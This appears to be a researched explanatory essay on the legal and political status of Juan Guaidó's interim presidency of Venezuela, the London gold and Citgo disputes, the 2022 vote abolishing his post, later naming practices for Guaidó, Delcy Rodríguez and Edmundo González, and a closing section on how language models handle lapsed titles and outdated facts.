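
Britain withdrew its recognition of Guaidó after the interim government disbanded in January 2023. Hunt's condition, credible presidential elections, had still not been met; recognition ended because the office no longer existed. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the Court of Appeal held in 2023 that Guaidó's executive acts from the period of recognition remain acts of a foreign state. His 2019 appointments could therefore keep their legal force in England after Britain stopped recognising him.

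Britain now recognised neither man, and the Commercial Court had to work out what should happen next. In January 2026, American forces captured Maduro, and Delcy Rodríguez took over in Caracas. Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary, told MPs that Britain was still withholding recognition to keep up pressure for a transition to democracy. She added that the Bank of England would make its own decisions, as City AM's *Future of Bank of England’s Venezuelan gold back in spotlight* reported.

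In August Rodríguez's government and part of the opposition, the two camps that had fought over the gold in London, agreed to seek its return together to help victims of the earthquakes of 24 June. A delegation from the assembly elected in 2015 represented the opposition in those talks, according to a post by the Venezuelan outlet El Diario reproduced in Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez sube el tono y exige al Banco de Inglaterra devolver* (2026). In September Britain and Venezuela announced that they would exchange ambassadors, and on 28 October Rodríguez told her ministers that there had been enough "excuses".

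A month later the gold was still in London. On 27 November the ruling party announced that a senior British official would visit Caracas to discuss it. Three representatives of the government and three of the opposition would then travel to London, according to Diario Libre's *Venezuela recibirá a delegado de Reino Unido en los "próximos días"* (2026). The Rio Times' *Caracas Says UK Official to Discuss Gold* (2026) valued the 31 tonnes at about $3.6 billion and found no statement from the British government or the Bank.

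The exchange of ambassadors does not settle who may give the Bank instructions. Britain had an ambassador in Caracas even while its courts did not treat Maduro as president "for any purpose". If ministers made no statement about Rodríguez, a judge following the Supreme Court's reasoning would have to decide who actually governs Venezuela, and that test would probably favour her. If ministers formally told the court that they did not recognise her, the judge would have to accept it. An agreement between the two Venezuelan sides might remove the need for a ruling, since the Bank went to court because it had received competing instructions.

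### Who controls Citgo in late 2026

The rule that US courts follow the president on recognition had helped Guaidó's allies, but it began to work against them when Washington formally recognised Rodríguez's government in 2026. She replaced the law firms that represented Venezuela in foreign courts, and by September La República's *Oposición venezolana perderá pronto el control de Citgo* (2026) reported that the opposition would soon lose control of Citgo. Since courts must also follow the president when he changes his mind, the reasoning in *Jiménez* would now support directors chosen by Rodríguez's side.

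On 14 September, the US Treasury amended a sanctions licence to prohibit anyone from appointing, removing or replacing directors at Citgo and its American parent companies without permission. Reuters' *Le Trésor américain empêche Citgo et ses sociétés mères de procéder à des changements de gouvernance* reported that the board had not undergone major changes since the opposition's takeover in 2019. Ciudad CCS's *Pdvsa prevé nombrar nuevas juntas directivas para sus filiales en EEUU* reported that PDVSA's lawyer told an American appeals court on 21 October that the company was preparing new boards. Recognition may give Rodríguez the right to choose Citgo's directors, but she still needs the Treasury's consent to use it.

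Venezuela may lose the company whichever side appoints the board. A federal court in Delaware has been auctioning PDV Holding's shares to pay the country's creditors, and in November 2025 it approved a $5.9 billion bid from Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott. That sale still needs Treasury approval and faces an appeal. On 30 November 2026 a rival bidder, the mining company Gold Reserve, offered $12.13 billion and asked the judge to reopen the auction, according to The Rio Times' *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (2026). Holders of a PDVSA bond also have a claim on Citgo shares, but the Treasury has barred them from enforcing it until at least 18 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Delays Bondholder Seizure of Citgo* (2026).

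### What the judgments do not settle

News reports often credit the judges with a decision that ministers made. Fox News' *UK keeps billions in Venezuelan gold reserves frozen at Bank of England* (2026) describes the Supreme Court as "ruling in favor of recognizing Juan Guaidó as president". The justices ruled that the British government had recognised him and that they had to accept this. Fox News and City AM also wrote that the High Court had sided with the Bank of England in 2020. In fact, the Bank had asked the court whom to obey, and Teare had found for the Guaidó Board. In Caracas, the summary in Rojas's *Alto funcionario británico vendrá por asunto del oro* (2026) attributes the loss of access to the gold to a "judicial decision" and leaves out the recognition policy behind it.

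Because of this difference, the case does not prove that Guaidó was president. No English court made a finding on who controlled Venezuela. The Guaidó Board accepted that Maduro had at least a degree of effective control, but argued that this was irrelevant to the questions before the court. The judges also did not decide whether the assembly had read Article 233 correctly. Duncan had said that it had, but he was speaking as a minister to explain a policy.

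Some of the courts' statements are unreliable as history. Teare held that Britain recognised Guaidó as head of state but not as head of government, and the distinction survived in the case because nobody appealed it. But Venezuela's constitution gives both roles to the president, so the distinction reflects how the lawyers argued rather than any office Guaidó claimed. In its background summary, the UK Supreme Court also says that the assembly and Guaidó announced on 15 January 2019 that he was interim president, and it omits his oath of 23 January.

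A reporter can safely write that the Supreme Court held in December 2021 that Britain had recognised Guaidó as interim president since February 2019. Stating as fact that he *was* interim president requires a separate argument about the constitution, control, or how much foreign recognition should count. Judges could not decide those questions because the law assigns recognition to ministers, but that rule does not bind historians or reporters.

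## The vote to end the interim government

Guaidó's mandate came up for renewal every January, and by the end of 2022 most of the opposition no longer wanted to renew it. That December, reportedly only four countries still recognised him as interim president (McKinley 2023, *Reflections on the End of Venezuela’s Interim Government*). On 21 December Alfonso Marquina, a deputy speaking for 69 of the 112 members of the opposition's assembly, proposed abolishing the interim government except for three bodies that looked after Venezuelan assets abroad.

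### Two votes, eight days apart

The deputies met by video the next day to vote on two proposals. According to the news site ALnavío, 72 voted to abolish the interim government, 23 voted for Guaidó's plan to extend it until 2024, and nine abstained. Reports often shorten this to "72 to 23", as though there had been a single motion. The Miami Herald's *In controversial vote, Venezuelan opposition moves to end Guaidó’s interim government* gives the result that way, but explains that the decision was preliminary and that the assembly would hold a final vote on 29 December.

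Guaidó tried to delay that vote by moving the session to 3 January, which he could do as president of the assembly. The majority refused to wait and met on Zoom on 30 December. After more than six hours of debate, 72 deputies voted to abolish the interim government, 29 voted to keep it and eight abstained. The party breakdown comes from Caracas Chronicles' *The Last Days of Guaido's Interim Government* (2023):

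| Vote on 30 December | Deputies | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish | 72 | Primero Justicia, Acción Democrática, Un Nuevo Tiempo, Movimiento por Venezuela |
| Keep | 29 | Voluntad Popular (Guaidó's party), La Causa R, Convergencia, Nuvipa, the July 16th Faction |
| Abstain | 8 | Encuentro Ciudadano, Proyecto Venezuela |

The majority gained no votes between the two sessions, while the other side gained six. Some of the 29 on that side were not Guaidó's followers. The July 16th Faction, which included supporters of the hardline opposition politician María Corina Machado, had opposed extending the interim government in 2021 but now took his side and called the majority's plan "a coup d'état".

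The night before the decisive vote, Guaidó offered to step aside and let the deputies choose another interim president. The opposition's supreme court in exile had urged them that day to keep the post even if they replaced him. The majority voted to abolish the post anyway, so Guaidó had no successor.

### What replaced the presidency

The deputies amended their 2019 transition statute to abolish the interim presidency and its diplomatic missions, but they kept the boards that Guaidó had appointed for PDVSA and the central bank. A new Council of Administration and Protection of Assets would oversee the foreign assets, and a second council would manage spending. The first would have five members, according to JURIST's *Venezuela opposition dissolves government of interim president*. The deputies also extended their own term by another year.

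On 5 January the opposition chose three new assembly leaders, all of whom lived abroad (Sequera and Armas, 2023, *Venezuela opposition appoints three exiled lawmakers to leadership*). Dinorah Figueroa became president of the assembly, but the amended statute did not make her interim president.

José Ignacio Hernández, the lawyer who had taken part in the assembly's legal discussions before Guaidó's oath, denied that the reform ended the interim government. In an article written after the first reading, he argued that the term "interim government" described the bodies that answered to the *presidente encargado* and had never been a legal concept. The most important of those bodies, the boards, would survive under the assembly's control, so in his view the deputies were abolishing the title but keeping much of what it had been for. He is right about the boards, but the loss of the embassies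 and of the special attorney who defended the state abroad was more than a change of name.

### The case for ending it

The four majority parties gave their reasons in a communiqué of 27 December, published by Confirmado (2022). On legal grounds, they argued that the interim government was designed to lead the country to free elections, guided by the thirty-day period in Article 233, but that after four years nobody had called any. They also cited corruption scandals in the handling of state assets and a changed international situation. They wrote that the interim government had "ceased to be useful" politically and did not interest citizens.

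The legal reason is awkward for the parties that gave it, because their own deputies had helped to postpone the thirty days in February 2019. A binding limit would have ended the title that month. The communiqué avoids this problem by treating the thirty days as a guide to what the post was for. That narrower argument is sound, because Guaidó had no prospect of holding an election.

There is some evidence for the political reason too. In a November poll reported by DW, 6 per cent of Venezuelans said they would support Guaidó in the opposition's presidential primary. The poll measured support for him more than for the interim presidency, but by then few people could have separated the two. The opposition had also stopped relying on the title in its dealings with Maduro. In August 2021 its negotiators signed a memorandum of understanding with his side. *The Interim Government of Venezuela Was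 Dissolved by Its Own Promoters* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, notes that the memorandum did not mention an interim president.

The majority had less standing to complain about corruption, because its parties had belonged to the interim government. The electoral journalist Eugenio Martínez accused them of discovering illegal practices that they had earlier endorsed or kept quiet about.

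Tomás Guanipa of Primero Justicia defended ending the interim government by saying, "We are being realistic," as quoted in the Buenos Aires Times' *Venezuelan opposition dissolves Guaido's 'interim government'* (2022).

### The case against

Guaidó said the 72 legislators had "capitulated" by giving up a tool for fighting Maduro. His allies raised more specific objections, on constitutional and financial grounds.

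Some of the opposition's best-known jurists made the constitutional objection. Brewer-Carías published a 31-page paper calling the proposal "a great and unconstitutional folly". Hernández argued that either Maduro was president and there was no *presidente encargado*, or he was not and Article 233 put the head of the assembly in charge. The constitution had no third arrangement in which the legislature itself did the president's work. If the deputies were tired of Guaidó, Hernández wrote, they could have elected another head of the assembly, who would have become the new *presidente encargado*.

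Whether the assembly could abolish the title depends on where the title came from. If the presidency passed automatically to the head of the assembly, as Brewer-Carías argued in 2019, then the deputies could not remove it by amending a statute, and Figueroa acquired it on 5 January whether she wanted it or not. The better account is that the title rested on the assembly's analogy and its own statute, in which case the assembly could presumably withdraw it.

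This argument does not support the asset council. The deputies could stop calling anyone president, but that would not give them the right to run state property themselves, so Hernández's objection seems right to me here. He added that an assembly managing the assets could hardly supervise its own management. He also suggested a possible motive, that the deputies needed the central bank's money in New York to keep drawing their pay in dollars.

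The objection about money was based on the reason foreign courts had accepted the boards, which was that a recognised president had appointed them. Hernández warned that the authority to use the central bank's account at the Federal Reserve depended on a 2019 American declaration in favour of Guaidó as *presidente encargado*, which might not apply to a committee. The majority parties replied in their communiqué that Maduro's government would never get the assets and that they had checked this with their international allies.

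The two sides disagreed about who would be to blame if the assets abroad were lost. Juan Miguel Matheus of Primero Justicia told the assembly that the British, American and Portuguese governments would have to answer for handing assets to a human rights violator. Freddy Guevara of Voluntad Popular replied that if the gold in London was lost, those who had voted to dissolve the interim government would be at fault. The gold was not lost in the London courts in 2023, but the critics of dissolution were right that the majority was taking a legal risk, because the assurances of friendly governments could not bind a judge.

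### Washington from 30 December to 4 January

A year earlier, Price (2022) had stated for the State Department, in *U.S. Recognition of Venezuela's 2015 National Assembly and Interim President Guaidó*, that the United States recognised the 2015 assembly as the last remaining democratic institution "and Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president".

After the first reading, a spokesperson for the White House National Security Council promised continued support for the interim government "regardless of what form it takes". Some reports date this statement to Friday 30 December and present it as the American response to the final vote, but the Miami Herald had printed the same words a week before. The Buenos Aires Times reported no immediate comment from Washington on the day of the vote. According to Caracas Chronicles, an unnamed official had told the Washington Post that the United States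 would recognise whatever body the opposition came up with, and would still call it "the interim government" to promote talks with Maduro.

On 3 January the State Department issued a new version of Price's sentence. As quoted in ANI's *US negates legitimacy of Venezuela's Nicolas Maduro as interim president* (2023), it recognised the 2015 assembly in almost the same words and welcomed the extension of its authority, but the words about Guaidó had gone. (The headline gives Maduro a title that only his rival had claimed.)

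Reporters asked Price about the change three times that afternoon, according to the transcript of the US State Department's *Department Press Briefing* (2023). Asked whether the United States still recognised Guaidó as interim president, Price said that it recognised the 2015 assembly. Asked again, he said that Guaidó "remains a member" of that assembly. A reporter then asked, "So not as the president of the transition government, right?" Price came very close to confirming this, answering that the assembly had made its own decisions and that Washington would respect them.

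The next day John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, declined to "get into hypotheticals" when asked the same question, although the deputies had already voted five days earlier, according to Reuters' *Washington coy on Venezuela's Guaido, still recognizes 2015 National Assembly* (2023). That evening a senior State Department official gave a direct answer in Axios' *U.S. no longer recognizes Guaidó as Venezuela's president, Biden official confirms*. The official said the assembly now regarded Guaidó as one of its members and not as interim president, because the interim government no longer existed, and that the administration was "following their lead."

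### Dropping Guaidó without accepting Maduro

Guaidó had warned that abolishing his post would open the way to recognising Maduro. The United States still did not recognise Maduro, and the vote gave it no logical reason to. It objected to his 2018 election, which a vote among his opponents in 2022 could not make legitimate. "He is illegitimate," Price said of Maduro at the briefing, and he confirmed that sanctions would stay in place. The four majority parties had taken the same position in their communiqué.

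Price also distinguished dealing with Maduro's government from recognizing it. He said American officials had negotiated with it over detained Americans without accepting Maduro as Venezuela's legitimate leader.

Other governments took the same position. Global Affairs Canada said in *Canada’s statement on the recent vote by the Venezuelan National Assembly* (2023) that it respected both the end of the interim government and the assembly's decision to extend its own authority. Rutley told the British Parliament that the UK government still did not accept Maduro's administration as legitimate.

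As a result, the United States recognised a legislature in Venezuela but no president. A foreign government can decline to name a president. Hernández would say that the constitution does not allow this, but his two options concern who holds the office under Venezuelan law. The difficulty was practical, and CSIS called it a "gray zone". When a reporter asked Price whether any body could still administer the assets, he could say only that the assembly would decide whether one person, a group or "some sort of consultative body" should represent it.

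### Four dates for the end of the title

Writers who accept that Guaidó's title lasted until the reform still disagree about the day on which it ended.

| Date | Event | Use as an end date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2022 | First reading | An error |
| 30 December 2022 | Final vote | Correct for the decision to abolish the post |
| 4 January 2023 | American official speaks to Axios | Correct only for the confirmed end of US recognition |
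| 5 January 2023 | Old mandate expires and the reform takes effect | The best date for the end of Guaidó's tenure |

*Opposition votes to end Juan Guaido's "interim government"* (2022) gives the first date, stating that a vote on 22 December ended the interim government. It is a short entry by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy. But the bill still had to go to a committee and return for a second vote, so the deputies had eight more days in which they could have changed their minds.

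Most news reports use 30 December, the date the assembly voted. Rutley's statement is more exact because he adds that the vote to disband the interim government and the post of interim president was "with effect from 5 January 2023". The assembly's previous extension, which began on 5 January 2022, was due to end the same day, as Monitoreamos reported when the deputies approved it. In Washington, two senior Republicans also treated 5 January as the end, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Risch on End of Venezuelan Interim President Guaidó's Term* (2023).

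Some evidence points to an earlier end. Caracas Chronicles reports that Guaidó's ambassadors lost their functions immediately after the vote, and the official who spoke to Axios on 4 January already referred to the interim government in the past tense. Of the three, only Rutley was giving the reform's legal starting date, so 5 January 2023 is the better end date for a list of offices. A sentence such as "the assembly voted on 30 December 2022 to abolish the post" is correct whichever end date is used.

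## What Guaidó has been called since 2023

After the reform of the transition statute took effect on 5 January 2023, Guaidó was no longer interim president, even for the governments that thought he had been. Many of the usual descriptions of his past role still take a position on whether he ever held the office.

In October 2023, six months after Guaidó fled to the United States, Maduro's government issued a warrant for his arrest. The charges included usurping public functions, which implies that those functions were never his.

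### "Former interim president"

In January 2026, after American forces captured Maduro, a South Florida television programme interviewed Guaidó. The written account, CBS News' *Juan Guaidó reflects on Maduro's capture and Venezuela's uncertain future*, begins with the words "Former interim Venezuelan president". Two paragraphs later, it describes him as an opposition leader whom Washington and "more than 50 other countries" recognised in 2019.

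Calling Guaidó a "former interim president" asserts that he once held the office, just as calling someone a former judge asserts that they were once a judge. Describing him as "recognised as interim president" reports only what governments did. That description is true on any reading of Article 233, and it stays true after those governments stop recognising him.

Editors can fairly defend a headline by saying that they identify people by the most important post readers associate with them, and that nobody takes a three-word description for a constitutional ruling. But this practice lets a title become more secure over time. In 2019 the Washington Free Beacon listed CBS among the outlets that called Guaidó "opposition leader". Seven years later a CBS article gave him the presidential title in its first line, although his own side had abolished the post by then. One interview does not amount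 to a policy, but the change is easy to understand, because people have less reason to contest a title that nobody is claiming.

The second CBS phrase omits what those countries recognised Guaidó *as*. Perfil, an Argentine outlet that also interviewed him in January 2026, is more complete, describing him as recognised by numerous countries as interim president between 2019 and the end of 2022, but this leaves out the fall from more than 50 governments to reportedly four. Perfil's first line still calls him *expresidente interino*. Both articles put the unqualified claim first, so a reader who stops early sees only that.

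### Former deputy, opposition leader, traitor

Two Venezuelan outlets left out the presidential title in June 2026, when they reported on Guaidó's interview with the actor Franklin Virgüez. Runrun.es introduced him as an *exdiputado* (former deputy) and mentioned the interim government "that he led". La Verdad's *Guaidó propone que Machado se someta a unas primarias* (2026) called him an *exdiputado* and a *dirigente opositor* (opposition leader), and did not mention the interim government. These choices may be weak evidence of what the editors believed, because Runrun.es noted that it had written the text with legal threats to the Venezuelan press in mind, and La Verdad credited its report to another site, El Cooperante.

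"Former deputy" isn't entirely neutral either, because the 2015 assembly extended its own mandate and was still negotiating with the government in August 2026. The term implies either that the extension was invalid or that Guaidó has since given up his seat. *El largo camino hacia la reconstrucción* (2026), from Argentina's public radio station Radio Nacional, mentions him only as head of the National Assembly in 2020, but even that description favors his side of the dispute with Luis Parra.

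Russian state media largely kept their 2019 wording. In January 2026, Sputnik's *Héroes y traidores*, part of a series on "traitors" who helped American interference in Latin America, reported that Guaidó had proclaimed himself "interim president of Venezuela" outside constitutional procedure, with the title in quotation marks. Some of the item is accurate, including the statement that he never exercised real power inside the country. But it names no foreign backer except the United States and leaves out the transition statute. Its account of the 2022 vote refers to "his interim government" without quotation marks, perhaps because it is awkward to report that a government ended while denying that it existed.

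### Wikipedia's term of office

By late 2026, the summary box in English Wikipedia's entry on Guaidó listed "Interim President of Venezuela" among his offices, with a term from 23 January 2019 to 5 January 2023 marked "Disputed with Nicolás Maduro". It showed Maduro as both his predecessor and his successor.

The dates are defensible, since they run from the oath to the day the reform took effect. The other two lines are harder to defend because, read literally, they mean Maduro left the presidency in January 2019 and returned four years later, which neither side in Venezuela believed. The word "disputed" helps, but it contradicts the lines below it. Wikipedia's format suits offices that pass from one person to the next, and editors could have left both lines empty.

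The box also ends Guaidó's membership of the assembly on 5 January 2021 but has him presiding over it until 5 January 2023, two years after he stopped being a member. The first date follows the constitutional term, and the second follows the deputies' extension of it. Either choice is reasonable, but an editor who ends his membership in 2021 has no basis for having him preside until 2023, or for the last two years of the interim presidency.

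The entry's opening text states that the National Assembly declared Guaidó acting president on 23 January 2019, although the assembly held no such vote that day. It also gives 88 as the number of countries that recognised him, well above the 60 that Maduro's ambassador to the UN gave in 2021.

### Delcy Rodríguez's title

Since January 2026, "Venezuela's interim president" has usually meant Delcy Rodríguez, the executive vice-president. The supreme tribunal put her in charge the day Maduro was captured. Her brother Jorge, the speaker of the National Assembly elected under Maduro's government, swore her in two days later, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

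Her formal title, *presidenta encargada*, follows the wording of the tribunal's order. It is the feminine form of the title Guaidó claimed, but has a different legal basis. Guaidó relied on Article 233 of the constitution, which covers permanent absences. The Tribunal Supremo de Justicia relied on Article 234, which covers temporary ones, and on Article 239, under which the vice-president stands in for the president. The tribunal admitted that the constitution did not literally provide for what had happened, much as the deputies in 2019 had admitted that the constitution had no express solution for a usurped presidency.

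The judges called Maduro's absence "forced" and declined to decide whether it was temporary or permanent. This mattered because the vice-president can cover a temporary absence for 90 days, which the assembly can extend by another 90, while a permanent absence would have required an election within 30 days under Article 233. Fortune (2026) reported that the court had declared the absence temporary. Buenos Aires Times' *Venezuela’s Supreme Court orders VP Delcy Rodríguez to temporarily take charge* (2026) reported more accurately that the judges had stopped short of declaring Maduro permanently absent.

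José Ignacio Hernández, the lawyer who had defended Guaidó's post in 2022, objected within two days of the ruling. He argued in *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela after Maduro* (2026) that "forced absence" was an invention that let Rodríguez serve indefinitely. He compared the ruling with January 2013, when the same chamber let Maduro, then vice-president, stand in for the ailing Hugo Chávez without declaring a vacancy.

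Later events supported his warning about the time limit. The first 90 days ended on 3 April, and three days later Rodríguez was still in office, according to WLRN's *Venezuela’s Delcy Rodríguez remains acting president after her initial 90-day appointment expired* (2026). Lawmakers had not publicly voted to extend her term, and Maduro was still officially president under the court's order, as Newsday (2026) noted. The 180 days ran out on 3 July, and trade unions called protests against what they considered a "usurpation" of power, according to MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026). The National Assembly had used the same word against Maduro in 2019. César Pérez Vivas, an opposition politician quoted in La Opinión's *Venezuela cumplió seis meses sin Maduro*, demanded that the legislature declare the presidency vacant and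 called its silence a "constitutional omission".

A presidential election was then due within 30 days, according to Caracas Chronicles' reading of the constitution, but none took place. MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reports that Rodríguez promised elections in October without setting a date, and Hindustan Times' *Venezuelan Opposition figure Gonzalez Urrutia returns home after 2 years in exile* reports that she still had not set one in early December.

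As of December 2026, Rodríguez governs as acting president. The United States recognises her government, and its top diplomat in Caracas, John Barrett, attended her speech to the assembly on 1 December (The Rio Times, *Venezuela Unveils Three-Phase Recovery Plan*, 2026). Britain was withholding recognition in January but agreed in September to exchange ambassadors. She depends less on recognition than Guaidó did because she runs the state from inside Venezuela. Her legal title, like his, is weak because both stayed on past the constitution's time limit without holding an election.

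News outlets have treated the two titles differently. Sputnik's *El control de los hidrocarburos está en manos del Estado venezolano* (2026) called Rodríguez *presidenta encargada* without quotation marks. A TIME headline (2026) called her "Venezuelan President", without "acting", four weeks after the 180 days had run out. Lombardi's *Delcy Rodríguez como encargada del régimen acentúa la crisis institucional en Venezuela*, a hostile article in a Miami newspaper, kept *encargada* but put her in charge of "the regime" instead of the presidency.

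### Two interim presidents and two interim governments

The English titles do not distinguish Guaidó from Rodríguez. The Reuters report *Venezuela's Supreme Court orders Delcy Rodriguez become interim president*, credited to Genn, uses "interim president" for Rodríguez in the headline and "acting president" in the text. Wikipedia lists Guaidó as "Interim President" and Rodríguez as "Acting President", but a reader cannot rely on that difference elsewhere.

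Spanish terms don't distinguish Guaidó from Rodríguez much better than English ones. Perfil's opening sentence calls him the *expresidente interino* and her the *presidenta encargada*, although *encargado* was Guaidó's official title too. El Pingüino's *Presidenta interina de Venezuela anuncia indultos para presos políticos* calls Rodríguez both *interina* and *encargada*.

"Interim government" is even more confusing. The Portuguese report *Delcy Rodríguez anuncia indultos em casos de violência política* (dnoticias.pt, December 2026) uses the phrase for Rodríguez's administration, which has held a dialogue with the 2015 National Assembly. Before 2023 it meant the offices and boards that this assembly had set up with Guaidó. A reader who knew only the older meaning would think the assembly had held the dialogue with bodies it had helped create. Once Rodríguez leaves office, "Venezuela's former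 interim president" could also mean either her or Guaidó.

### Edmundo González, "president-elect"

The opposition has had another claimant to the presidency since the July 2024 presidential election. Edmundo González, a retired ambassador, ran against Maduro after the authorities barred the opposition leader María Corina Machado. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner, but the opposition published tallies from most polling stations that showed a landslide for González.

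Many governments sided with González but did not call him interim president. The United States and others recognised him as the actual winner, according to KBIA's *Edmundo González, Venezuela's election winner, returns from exile in Spain* (2026). El Español's *Edmundo González regresa a Venezuela tras dos años exiliado* (2026) reports that the United States, the European Parliament and several Latin American countries recognised him as "president-elect". Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, did so five days after the vote, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Edmundo González Urrutia vuelve a Venezuela*.

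The two men's claims are enough to explain the difference. Guaidó's claim depended on Venezuela having no elected president. González says he won the election, so calling him interim president would have weakened his case. Some governments may also have wanted to avoid recognising another president who controlled nothing, but this is a guess, since no government gives it as a reason in the coverage of González's return.

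A government also commits itself to less when it calls someone "winner" or "president-elect". It is expressing a view about an election, which it can hold while dealing with whoever is in power. The Trump administration did this in 2026 when it chose to work with Rodríguez.

"President-elect" normally applies only between an election and the inauguration, so the title has become odd with time. Maduro took the oath for the disputed term in January 2025, yet Machado still called González "our President-Elect" when he flew home on 3 December 2026. That week, La Nación's *Edmundo González Urrutia volvió a Venezuela tras dos años de exilio* (2026) put "president-elect" in quotation marks, attributed it to the opposition and several countries, and noted that he had never formally served as president. NTN24's *Arropado por la bandera venezolana y recibido por María Corina* called him the "legitimate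 president" in its own voice. La Verdad's *González Urrutia regresa al país tras más de dos años* (2026) called him a former presidential candidate, which nobody disputes. His 2024 arrest warrant included "usurpation of functions", according to El Litoral's *Tras dos años de exilio* (2026), the same kind of charge Guaidó had faced a year earlier.

On his return, González described himself as the "custodian of a mandate", and he and Machado are calling for a new presidential election. Guaidó has not revived his own claim. When Perfil asked him whether González should take office or the country should vote again, he preferred González, though he expected the transition to end in a new election.

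## How language models handle a title that has lapsed

Chatbots run on language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. A model learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, which very probably includes the statements, news reports and encyclopedia entries that disagreed about Guaidó's title. No published experiment appears to have tested what models call him, but researchers and journalists have tested how models answer when an office changes hands, and one of those tests concerned Venezuela.

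### How a model comes to repeat the title

For almost four years, American officials used "Interim President" as Juan Guaidó's current title, and many other governments did so for part of that time. Documents from that period, such as statements from 2019, are still in circulation with the title beside his name. A model can learn only from later documents that the title ended.

Probably far fewer articles date from after Guaidó lost the title and left Venezuela, because the press then had less reason to write about him. Nobody seems to have counted them, so this is a guess. The imbalance would matter because models recall a fact more reliably when it appears often in their training text. Large models also retain more of the rare facts than small ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured this with 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 models of known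 size, scores closely tracked size, and newer models did no better than older ones of similar size. The paper also cites research on "knowledge overshadowing", in which a popular fact suppresses a less popular one. Li's questions covered facts such as founding years and researchers' specialities, not presidents. If the pattern carries over, a small model could easily reproduce "interim president" and miss the vote that abolished the post.

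The knowledge cut-off, the date after which a model's training text holds little or nothing, is by now a poor explanation for errors about Guaidó. Any model trained on plenty of text from 2023 could have learned that his title had lapsed. The cut-off causes more trouble with Delcy Rodríguez, who took charge in January 2026 and is also called "interim president" in English. If a model's training text stops in 2025 and a user asks about "Venezuela's interim president", Guaidó is the obvious match.

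Many chatbots can also search the web and add what they find to the user's question. A search for those same words might return a White House statement from 2019, a CBS article from 2026 about the "former interim Venezuelan president", and last week's news about Rodríguez. The White House statement is an official source, and if the search tool passes on its text without the date, there is little evidence in the model's input that it is seven years old. Searching in Spanish has the same problem, because *presidente encargado* is just as ambiguous.

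### Outdated, one-sided, or about someone else

"Guaidó is Venezuela's interim president" is an outdated fact. Even the governments that accepted his title in 2022 would reject the sentence today, so a model can correct it without taking sides.

"Guaidó was president of Venezuela from 2019 to 2023" is one-sided because it asserts something that Maduro's government always denied and lawyers still dispute. "Guaidó, who pretended to be president" is one-sided in the other direction. The writer has to reword both, and more recent information won't help, because nothing since 2022 has settled the argument over Article 233.

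The sentence "In September 2026 interim president Juan Guaidó agreed to exchange ambassadors with Britain" has the wrong referent, meaning it gives the title to the wrong person. The agreement is real, but Rodríguez's government made it. This may be the hardest of these errors for a reader to catch, because a quick check would confirm that the event happened and that Venezuela's interim president was involved.

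Training a model never to put "interim president" beside Guaidó's name would stop it from calling him the current office-holder. But the model might then describe the recognitions of 2019 without mentioning what governments had recognised him as.

### Tests with new facts about office-holders

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested whether models can use a corrected fact to answer a question that depends on it. Their 500 general-knowledge questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and were current to September 2025. One example asks for the birthplace of the British prime minister's spouse. A model with old training text may start from Rishi Sunak instead of Keir Starmer and so give the wrong birthplace.

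The researchers first asked each model about each fact ten times to find the gaps in its knowledge. They then asked the full question with and without the missing facts. An answer passed their strictest test only if it was correct and the reasoning used every fact it needed.

| Model | Passed without the new facts | Passed with the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 12.5% | 13.1% |
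| Qwen-3 (1.7 billion) | 4.5% | 83.6% |
| Qwen-3 (8 billion) | 10.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% |

Supplying the right fact helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. Further training on the new facts helped the larger Qwen model even less, raising its score from 10.3 to 10.4 per cent. The researchers also supplied the missing facts for all 500 questions at once, which is a little closer to what a web search returns. The smaller Qwen model's score then fell from 83.6 to 22.2 per cent, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8.

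Feng and colleagues also noticed that a model could rely on the wrong president and still reach the right answer if the two presidents' spouses shared a birthplace. A test that marks only final answers would miss this mistake, so anyone checking a model for outdated titles needs to read the whole answer.

Search results can also be wrong, so a model can err by accepting them as well as by ignoring them. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested both risks on seven models. They asked each model repeatedly whether a claim was true, and treated it as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. When shown accurate evidence, the models corrected only about 25 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) to 44 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of their confident errors. When shown false evidence, they kept between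 30 per cent (Llama3-8B) and 72 per cent (DeepSeek-v3) of their confident correct verdicts.

The researchers found that models were generally better at taking in missing or outdated facts than at giving up confident mistakes, which is mildly encouraging for a title that has simply lapsed. But old pages about Guaidó don't fit neatly into either half of the experiment, because the model has to accept them for one purpose and resist them for another. A government statement from 2019 may be accurate evidence of whom that government recognised then, but misleading evidence of who holds the office now.

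### Telling the model what year it is

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that an obvious remedy, putting today's date in the instructions a model receives before the user's question, changes less than it seems to. They compared the year a model states when asked with the year its grammar implies. To find the implied year, they gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and measured whether a past-tense verb was more likely to follow than a present or future one. They took the first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely as the model's implied present.

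They then told a small model, trained to use a date in its instructions, that it was a different year. Across 351 target years, the model stated the new year correctly 94.6 per cent of the time, but the year implied by its verbs matched the target in only 1.7 per cent of cases. Larger models from the Gemma and Qwen families often did better, but for the best one, the implied year matched only 53.3 per cent of the targets.

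Those target years ran from 1900 to 2250, but models are usually used a year or two after training, so the headline figure exaggerates the practical problem. The experiment also tested verbs, not titles. It still gives a reason to doubt that a date in the instructions will fix everything, because a model could correctly give the year as 2026 and then describe Guaidó in the present tense, as if it were 2021.

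The same experiments suggest that dates inside the text may work better. When the researchers traced how one model chose its verb, the year in the sentence had the most influence. If models process titles the way they process verbs, which nobody has shown, they would handle "interim president, 2019 to 2023" more reliably than "interim president Juan Guaidó", which contains no year.

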